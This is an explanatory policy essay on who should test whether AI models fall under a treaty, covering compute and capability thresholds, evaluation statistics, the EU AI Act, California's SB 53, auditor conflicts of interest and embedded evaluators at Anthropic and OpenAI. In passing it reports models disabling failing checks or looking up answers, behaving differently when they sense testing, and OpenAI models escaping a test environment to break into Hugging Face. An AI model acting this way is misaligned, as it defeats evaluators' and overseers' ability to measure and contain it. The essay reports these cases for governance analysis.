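# Who Should Test Whether an AI Model Falls Under a Treaty

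## What has to be decided, and who could decide it

A treaty on advanced AI would place special duties on the developers of certain models, such as letting auditors in, guarding the model against theft, or halting its development until others judge it safe. No such treaty is in force, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several, and some governments have passed similar domestic laws. Each of these drafts and laws needs a way to identify the models it applies to. A *covered model* is one to which the duties apply, and a *coverage decision* is a binding ruling on whether a particular model is covered.

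The duties take time and money, and there is no reason to impose them on most AI models, such as spam filters or programs that transcribe speech. A treaty therefore needs a *threshold*, the test score or amount of training computation at which a model becomes covered. Any threshold is a little arbitrary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides models into two groups, so drafters have to compromise between what worries them and what someone can measure.

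### Counting operations or measuring ability

The most common threshold is based on training computation, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. In *Explaining frontier model*, Rijo (2026) gives the thresholds in current law as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

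Training computation has advantages as a treaty threshold. More of it has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, so the duties can apply before a dangerous model exists. The chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can count them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

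Training computation has become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that developers were turning from ever larger training runs to models that reason for longer when answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this as one of four ways to get a leading model while staying under a training threshold; the others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, and expanding an existing model. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A treaty with California's threshold would have exempted them. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*,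 called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation; a reply pointed out that the company's largest models may still have used more. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK also all rely on computation figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

The other usual threshold is measured capability, under which a model is covered if it completes enough of a set of tasks. This targets what the treaty is meant to govern. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines its goal in terms of AIs "above a specified capability level". Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, falls between the two thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in November 2026 as one basis for common limits. Kaplan values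 it for forecasting, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

Many proposals combine the lines, using computation as a first filter and then having testers examine the models it catches. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* keeps computation as the trigger and uses tests to readjust the threshold over time. Both approaches require someone to test models, and the result depends heavily on who does it.

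### One evaluation, step by step

The *tester* is whoever runs the measurements. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside testers. A tester might follow it, for example, under a treaty concerned with a model's ability to break into computer systems.

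The tester first writes down what it wants to measure and chooses tasks that represent it. Tasks that every strong model solves can't show differences between those models. Tasks that have circulated online may be in the training data, so a model can recall answers it could not have worked out, which testers call contamination. One remedy is to keep the tasks secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme in which the US standards agency NIST does this. Secrecy is awkward under a treaty because states have to agree on the tasks, and a state that has read them can pass them to its own developers. Good tasks are also expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the testing company EquiStamp said that a harder hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000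 to $100,000 each.

The next decision is what access the tester gets. A tester can send prompts to the developer's online service, or it can run the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run, alter and copy the model. A tester using the service gets the version the developer chooses to serve, which may have safeguards that refuse hacking requests or may be compressed and perform worse. A tester with the weights can remove the safeguards and train the model further. But having the weights doesn't guarantee a fair test, because a tester that sets up its own copy badly will measure a damaged model.

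Then the tester tries to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. In this step, called *elicitation*, a skilled team will find more of that ability than a lazy one. But a tester who keeps adjusting prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score will inflate it. NAAIMES therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and reporting results only on the 20 to 30% held back. If a treaty required 100 tasks for the final score, this rule would call for about 230 to 400 more for practice.

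Scoring often requires judgment. A program can check whether the model retrieved a hidden file, but for open-ended answers testers often use another AI model as the judge, and they need to compare its marks with human ones. Someone also has to decide how many attempts to allow. If a model has a 44% chance of success on every task at each try, allowing two tries raises its expected score to about 69%, though the rise would be smaller in practice because real tasks differ in difficulty. The tester also has to read the records for cheating, because models sometimes look up the answer online or disable the check they are failing.

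The last thing to decide is the margin of error. Many testers leave it out, but *evalci* (2026) notes that running the same model again can change its score by more than the published difference between that model and a competitor.

### One model, two scores

Suppose a treaty covers any model that completes at least 50 of 100 agreed tasks. A developer builds a model in the *home state*, the state with jurisdiction over its development. The home state's institute scores the model at 44, which would exempt it. Another state's institute scores it at 57, which would bring it under the treaty. That second state, the *challenging state*, disputes the home state's position.

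Chance could account for some of the gap between the two scores. A success rate p measured on n tasks has a standard error, or typical chance deviation, of √(p(1−p)/n). With 100 tasks, this is 5.0 points for both the home institute's 44% and the other institute's 57%. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 34 to 54 for the home institute and from 47 to 67 for the other. Both intervals contain 50. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would score 44 or less about one time in seven, and 57 or more about one time in ten. The 13-point gap has a standard error of √(5.0² + 5.0²), or about 7.0 points. The gap is therefore 1.9 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold of about two for ruling out chance.

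But this calculation applies only if each institute drew its own 100 tasks, and here both used the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons. Suppose the model solved 40 tasks in both tests, 39 in neither, 4 only at the home institute and 17 only at the other. The standard error of the gap then falls to 4.4 points. The gap is about three times that, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

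The margin on a single score depends on what the treaty means by its 100 tasks. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these exact questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the whole population of similar questions. Read literally, "50 of 100 agreed tasks" means benchmark accuracy, so the only source of error is the model's inconsistency from one run to the next. If 80 tasks gave the same result on every run and the other 20 were coin flips, the standard error would be √(20 × 0.25), or 2.2 tasks, and a score of 44 would be clearly below the threshold of 50. If the drafters want the tasks to represent hacking ability in general, the 5-point margin applies.

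Even 5 points may be too few, because the formula assumes that errors on different tasks are independent, but a poor prompt or a biased judge affects many tasks at once. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the true errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported.

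Several causes other than chance could produce the gap, most of which NAAIMES warns testers about:

| Possible cause | What may have happened |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts and tools | The home institute used default prompts; the other spent weeks improving them |
| Reasoning effort | The other institute let the model work longer on each task |
| Attempts | One institute counted the first try, the other the best of several |
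| Safeguards | The model refused some of the home institute's tasks, which counted as failures |
| Serving | The home institute received a compressed or misconfigured copy |
| Version | The developer updated the model between the two tests |
| Grading | The two AI judges applied different standards |
| Contamination | The tasks leaked into the training data of the version that scored 57 |
| Cheating | The other institute left internet access on and the model found answers |
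| Awareness of testing | The model picked up cues that it was under test in one setting and behaved differently |

Weak elicitation and refusals make a model score below its actual ability, while contamination and cheating make it score above. When two scores differ, which one to believe depends on the cause, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

### The two errors

A coverage decision can err by covering a model that falls below the treaty's threshold or by exempting one that falls above it.

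If the model is wrongly covered, its developer has to pay for audits, accept delays, and perhaps reveal trade secrets. Customers wait longer for the model, and the home state becomes less competitive. A wrong exemption affects far more people. It endangers anyone the model might harm, including people in states that had no say, and it disadvantages rival developers who accepted restrictions on comparable models. The home state shares that danger but also keeps the benefits of the model. It therefore has reason to fear wrong coverage more than wrong exemption, while the challenging state has reason to fear the reverse, even if both are honest.

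Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to err toward inclusion when classifying the activities of AI companies. They acknowledge that the simplest safe definition would include everything and leave no room for work worth permitting. Both their reasoning and this limit also apply to classifying models. Researchers disagree about who should have to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues report that Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety.

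In the example, this choice matters more than the disagreement between the institutes. Suppose the treaty covers every model unless a score shows with 95% confidence that it falls below 50. With the 5-point standard error, a model must then score 41 or less to be exempt, so both 44 and 57 lead to coverage. If the treaty instead exempts every model unless a score shows with the same confidence that it exceeds 50, a model must score 59 or more to be covered, so both scores lead to exemption.

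### Five powers

The authority to test consists of at least five powers, which different parties can hold. The first is choosing the tests, including the pass mark and the rules on prompts and attempts. The second is running them. The third is deciding from the measurements whether the treaty covers the model. The party that does this is the *decider*, who need not be the tester. The fourth is reviewing the decision if a developer or a state objects, and the fifth is acting on it by imposing the duties and punishing evasion.

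Running tests is different enough from deciding whether a treaty covers a model that NAAIMES leaves the interpretation of results out of its guide. Choosing the tests deserves as much suspicion as deciding coverage, since a party that can make 60 of 100 tasks impossible can keep a model's score low without falsifying it. A contribution to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* similarly objects that under Executive Order 14409, a US order on testing AI models, one body both sets the standards and verifies models against them, and nobody outside it can catch its errors.

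### Four candidates and four questions

The first candidate for these powers is the developer, which under *self-certification* would test its own model and declare whether the treaty covers it. The second is a *national testing institute*, a government body that evaluates AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Rival states could also test each other's models, or watch the testing, which is called *reciprocal testing*. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), the main difficulties with reciprocal testing are making sure that the tester has the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having evaluations that work. Finally, a treaty could create an *international testing body* whose own staff would test models. These arrangements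 could also be combined, and Scholefield and colleagues propose a network of national institutes with the power to pause development.

Four questions help to compare them. One is whether the holder has a *conflict of interest*, meaning that it would gain from a particular answer whatever the model can do. A developer usually gains from exemption, and a rival state may gain from coverage, because coverage slows a competitor. Even without proof of cheating, such an interest gives the other side a reason to doubt the result. It can also influence honest choices, such as when to stop improving the prompts.

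*Access to the weights* means whether the tester can run the weights themselves, on whose computers, and how freely they can remove safeguards or train the model further. Access is separate from independence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

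*Ability to test* means having the staff, tasks and computing power to bring out what a model can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so the standard keeps rising.

The last question concerns *legitimacy*. A coverage decision is legitimate if the states it binds accept it as binding because of who made it and how, even when it goes against them. This differs from accuracy, which is whether the decision matches what the model can do. Suppose the challenging state's 57 is the better measurement. The home state may still refuse to obey a ruling that its rival made alone, with methods it could not inspect. If instead a panel that both states had agreed to in advance wrongly settles on 44, the challenging state may comply, leaving a model that should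 be covered outside the treaty.

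## Developers report their own models: the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a working procedure for deciding which models count as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Developers of these models must assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The developer first reports its own model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can then overrule the developer, acting for all member states through its AI Office. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), applies the rules to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the developer is based elsewhere, so American and Chinese companies have to report too.

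### Which models the Act covers

Article 51 covers any general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Testing every new model against that standard would be impractical, so the Act presumes that a model meets it if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria, listed in an annex, include the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of business users.

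The capability standard rises as the best models improve. A model that matched the best in 2025 may be just as dangerous in 2027, but its developer would have a better argument for exemption if newer models were far more capable. A treaty aimed at a particular danger, such as the ability to break into power grids, would need a fixed standard.

The European Commission has already had to answer some questions that treaty drafters would face. In its published answers to common queries, it treats all versions that a developer builds from the same large pre-training run (the first and usually longest stage of training) as one model, even if their names differ. Another company that modifies the model takes on the developer's duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Safeguards generally don't exempt a model, because the Commission looks at the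 risk the model would present without them.

Developers may choose how to count their computation. One method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 30 days. They perform 1.04 × 10^25 operations at 40% of peak speed, which is over the threshold, but only 0.91 × 10^25 at 35%, which is under it. The developer holds the logs needed to determine the correct percentage.

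### From the notice to the courts

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the notice to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The Commission expects developers to estimate their computation before a large run begins, because they must reserve chips in advance. Suppose a developer decides on 1 March to start a 90-day run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that day. Its notice is due by 15 March. At a steady pace, the run passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP around 31 March and ends around 30 May, so the Commission learns of the model two and a half months before training ends.

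The developer can argue in its notice that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, for example by submitting test results that put it well behind the leading models. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. Below the threshold the burden is reversed, so the developer need not report and the model stays exempt unless the Commission designates it. The Act therefore uses both default rules available for a treaty, and the FLOP count determines which applies. If the evidence on a model's abilities were as mixed as the scores of 44 and 57 in the earlier example, the Act would probably cover the model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and exempt it at 0.9 × 10^25.

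The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel can send an alert under Article 90 when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel must give reasons, but the Commission doesn't have to follow its advice.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, or to appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through the developer's online interface or by other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights by name. It permits evaluations only to check whether a developer is meeting its obligations, when documents have left this unclear, or to investigate the risks of models that are already covered. It doesn't list finding out whether an unreported model should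 be covered. The Commission could say that it was checking compliance with the duty to notify, but this is harder to argue for a model below 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission doesn't expect the developer of such a model to notify. An alert from the panel would give the Commission a stronger legal basis, because Article 90 then lets it use its powers to assess whatever the panel has raised.

After a designation, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. The developer may have replaced the model by then. A developer that thinks the Commission was wrong must challenge the decision in the EU courts, normally within two months. The judges can annul a designation, though on technical questions they have tended to look for clear errors and leave the assessment to the Commission. They have more freedom over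 fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

These remedies are for developers. Article 52 gives member states, competitors and citizens no procedure for contesting an exemption. They can complain, but the Commission "may" designate a model and is not required to. Under a treaty with the same rules, a state challenging an exemption could likewise complain but could not compel a designation.

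The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later but did not change the coverage procedure. The Commission's text of Article 52, consolidated to 27 July 2026, has no marked amendments, and the Commission still gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP.

### The record since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough. In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that, according to an AI Office official, larger developers had been hesitant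 to share information.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The Office must therefore have had at least a working list of covered models. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish such a list while protecting trade secrets, but no official list appears to be public.

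Most of the activity since then has concerned accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked about such incidents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

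By early December 2026, there was no public sign that any developer had contested its model's status, that the Commission had designated a model on its own initiative, or that it had completed an evaluation under Article 92. The number of notifications isn't public either. Developers may simply be complying, since a company that advertises its flagship model as the best in the world would struggle to argue that the model is ordinary. It may also be that nobody has closely examined the models just below the threshold. Either way, contested coverage decisions, the part of the procedure that matters most for a treaty, have no public track record.

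The Commission would also have few people to fight such a case. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the responsible unit has 36 staff. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI safety team has 38 of the AI Office's 145 staff. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the 2027 budget.

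### California leaves the question to the developer

Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, each developer decides for itself whether the law applies. Developers don't have to notify the state that they are covered, and the state doesn't designate them. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If a developer wrongly decides that the law doesn't apply, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a court then decides whether the law applied.

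*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the relevant expertise, while public bodies gain powers to verify their claims. According to the study, one of the choices California still has to make in implementing the law is which companies the rules should apply to.

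The five powers fall to different parties in the two systems:

| Power | European Union | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the test | EU legislators; the Commission can adjust the threshold and criteria | State legislature |
| Running it | Developer; the AI Office or its appointed experts can evaluate | Developer |
| Deciding coverage | Developer at first; the Commission can overrule it | Developer at first; a court if the attorney general sues |
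| Reviewing the decision | The Commission, on reassessment; EU courts | Higher courts, on appeal |
| Acting on it | The Commission | Attorney general, through the courts |

The two laws differ in practice when a capable model took little computation to train. California cannot cover such a model without changing its law, and Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models shows that this gap exists in practice. The Commission could designate such a model even if it fell below the EU's own, lower threshold.

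The drawback of this flexibility is that the Commission has a share in all five powers, and only the courts are fully independent of it. Companies accept this because they want to sell in Europe, but their home governments are less tolerant. Soares reports that after the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Unlike the EU's member states, the United States never agreed to be bound by the Commission's decisions, and an American developer's compliance doesn't show that the US government would accept a similar ruling under a treaty.

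### Why start with the developer

Self-reporting is fast because a developer can report a training run before it begins, whereas an outside tester has to wait for a working version of the model and then spend time on elicitation.

The developer also knows things that outsiders would struggle to work out. The Commission concedes that telling whether a new release is a new model may require unpublished details of the training process. With 36 or 38 staff, it could not collect such details for every model on the market. If developers handle the routine cases, a small office can concentrate on the doubtful ones.

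For a treaty, the main advantage of self-reporting may be that developers don't have to hand over a model's weights, since a notice consists of figures and arguments. A tester who receives a copy of the weights becomes one more target for thieves, and a state that regards its best model as a military asset is unlikely to give a copy to a rival. States could start exchanging notices long before they trust each other with anything more. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly argues that verification would have to begin with simpler methods, such as self-reporting and tamper-resistant records, because building checks into AI chips would take years. But the brief also states that self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight.

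Self-reporting works better for computation than for capability, because a FLOP count has a right answer that an auditor could later check against logs and electricity bills. A capability score depends on how thoroughly the tester draws out the model's abilities, so a developer that wants a low score only has to stop testing early. There is also good evidence from other industries that testers misreport when they depend on the company they are testing.

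However, a regulator can usually believe a company that declares its own model covered, because the company is accepting compliance costs, but a claim of exemption needs checking. Article 52 applies this distinction above the threshold, where a notice is enough to trigger the duties and an exemption requires evidence. Below the threshold, developers have to provide neither a notice nor evidence.

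### Models the regulator never hears about

Under Article 52, the Commission can designate an unreported model only once it "becomes aware" of it. The Future Society and other civil society groups wrote an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

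The Hugging Face break-in showed how much the Commission can depend on companies for information. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The EU had failed to hear about an accident, though the Commission may well have known about the models themselves. The incident also exposed a gap in the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the case was legally murky because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A developer could keep its strongest model in that exempt stage for some time, or use it only for its own research.

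How strongly the Act deters a developer from hiding a model depends mainly on how likely the Commission is to find out. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion faces a fine of up to €300 million. If it puts the chance of discovery at one in ten, the expected fine is at most €30 million, and hiding the model saves money whenever the treaty-like duties would cost more than that. If it puts the chance at one in two, the maximum expected fine rises to €150 million. The threat of a recall adds to the deterrent.

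The European Commission has several ways to find out about a model that its developer hasn't reported. Once the model is on sale, customers, rivals and the scientific panel can all try it, and a surprisingly strong model will attract attention whatever its FLOP count. A large training run also involves many people, any of whom might disclose it. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission announced an online tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models.

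These sources would be less help against a state that wanted to hide a model, because a government can keep the model off the market, classify the project and jail whistleblowers. The UN board describes another check that doesn't depend on release. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access to its chips. This would catch a developer that rents chips without giving notice, but it would be much less effective against a developer that owns its data centres or a state that controls both the developer and the supplier. A strong model trained below the threshold would also pass the check legally.

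## Conflicts of interest when the tested party chooses or pays the tester

A treaty could require an outside tester to check what a developer reports. In many industries, though, companies choose and pay their own testers, and a tester who finds too many problems may lose the customer to a more lenient rival.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants. Of these, 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The other 233, selected at random, were each randomly assigned an auditor, who earned a fixed fee from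 a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of these auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gases, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Firms that audited plants in both groups also reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the cut came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

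The experiment can't show which rule mattered most, because the 233 plants got all of them at once. The new fee was also high enough to pay for a proper audit, which the market price often wasn't. Repeating a fifth of the readings is probably a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because if an auditor falsifies five readings, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that the engineers will repeat at least one.

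### Why scores would gather just below a threshold

The false readings in Gujarat tended to fall just below the legal limit. An auditor gains nothing by making a plant look far cleaner than the law requires, and larger falsifications are easier to spot.

A treaty threshold creates the same incentive. If a treaty covers models that complete at least 50 of 100 tasks, a model that scores 49 is exempt, just like one that scores 20. If a model's true score is 57, a tester who wants to please its developer only needs to lower the score by eight points, perhaps by allowing the model fewer attempts.

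Scores might cluster just below the threshold because testers cheated or because developers really kept their models below it to avoid the treaty's duties. Repeat tests by another team can distinguish the two. The repeat scores will also fall just below the threshold if developers limited their models, but many will land above it if testers understated the results, as happened with the particulate readings in Gujarat.

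There are far fewer leading AI models than factories, so a treaty body would struggle to spot a suspicious pattern of scores just below the threshold. If honest scores close to the threshold are equally likely to fall on either side, three out of three would fall below it by chance one time in eight, and five out of five about 3% of the time. Several years might pass before five models scored that close. The treaty body therefore couldn't wait for a pattern to emerge and would have to repeat the tests on individual models.

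### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies also choose their outside testers, but the most prominent one, METR, is a nonprofit that relies on donations instead of fees. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The three METR researchers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

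Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the company withheld from the public. Some of those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore overestimate the monitoring and couldn't check the reviewers' reasons for disagreeing. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers say that Anthropic's comments led to only minor changes and altered none of their conclusions.

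In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the report's evidence didn't establish its conclusion. METR accepted the conclusion on other grounds. It published its review of the original text alongside an updated one so that readers could see what Anthropic had first submitted.

The case closest to a coverage decision came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic sets for AI that automates research. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.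 Whatever the reasons for this update, a developer that both sets a threshold and tests against it can change the threshold or the test when a model comes close.

Unlike the auditors under Gujarat's old rules, METR published several findings that were unwelcome to Anthropic. But Anthropic had less to lose than a polluting plant, because none of these reviews could stop a release or impose a legal duty, whereas the regulator in Gujarat could close a plant. A treaty would put the tester under much more pressure, and METR's record so far can't show how well it would withstand it.

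### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in the company's offices and use its equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

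METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, assessing how much AI was speeding up research there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. METR had the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether it was the only reason.

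OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access during the six-week pilot isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's safety committee will receive the unredacted findings.

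The terms vary between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's conditions, under which OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an employee has told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company still has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might want to buy it.

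| | METR's October review | METR's staff at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the tester | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR | METR; Anthropic provides equipment and use of its models | Transluce; OpenAI provides computing power and workspace |
| Who can redact | Anthropic | Anthropic, within limits | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
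| Who can publish | METR, unless Anthropic vetoes it | METR, with no veto | Transluce, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remain. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, which matters more for a treaty.

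Access can also influence a tester, much as a fee can. An evaluator needs access to do the work that earns its reputation and donations, and the company decides whether to grant it again. Transluce, for example, plans a broader assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, but the two haven't yet settled the details. A harsh report this winter might complicate those negotiations. There is no sign that this has influenced Transluce, but a rival state would have reason to worry that it could.

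Gujarat's remedy was to assign auditors at random, which works when many firms can do the job. But few organisations can test a leading AI model, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Treaty members would have to fund more testers before they could assign them at random.

### A regulator funded by the industry

If a single body did all the testing, companies couldn't choose a lenient tester. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit their models up to 30 days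 before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing models in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

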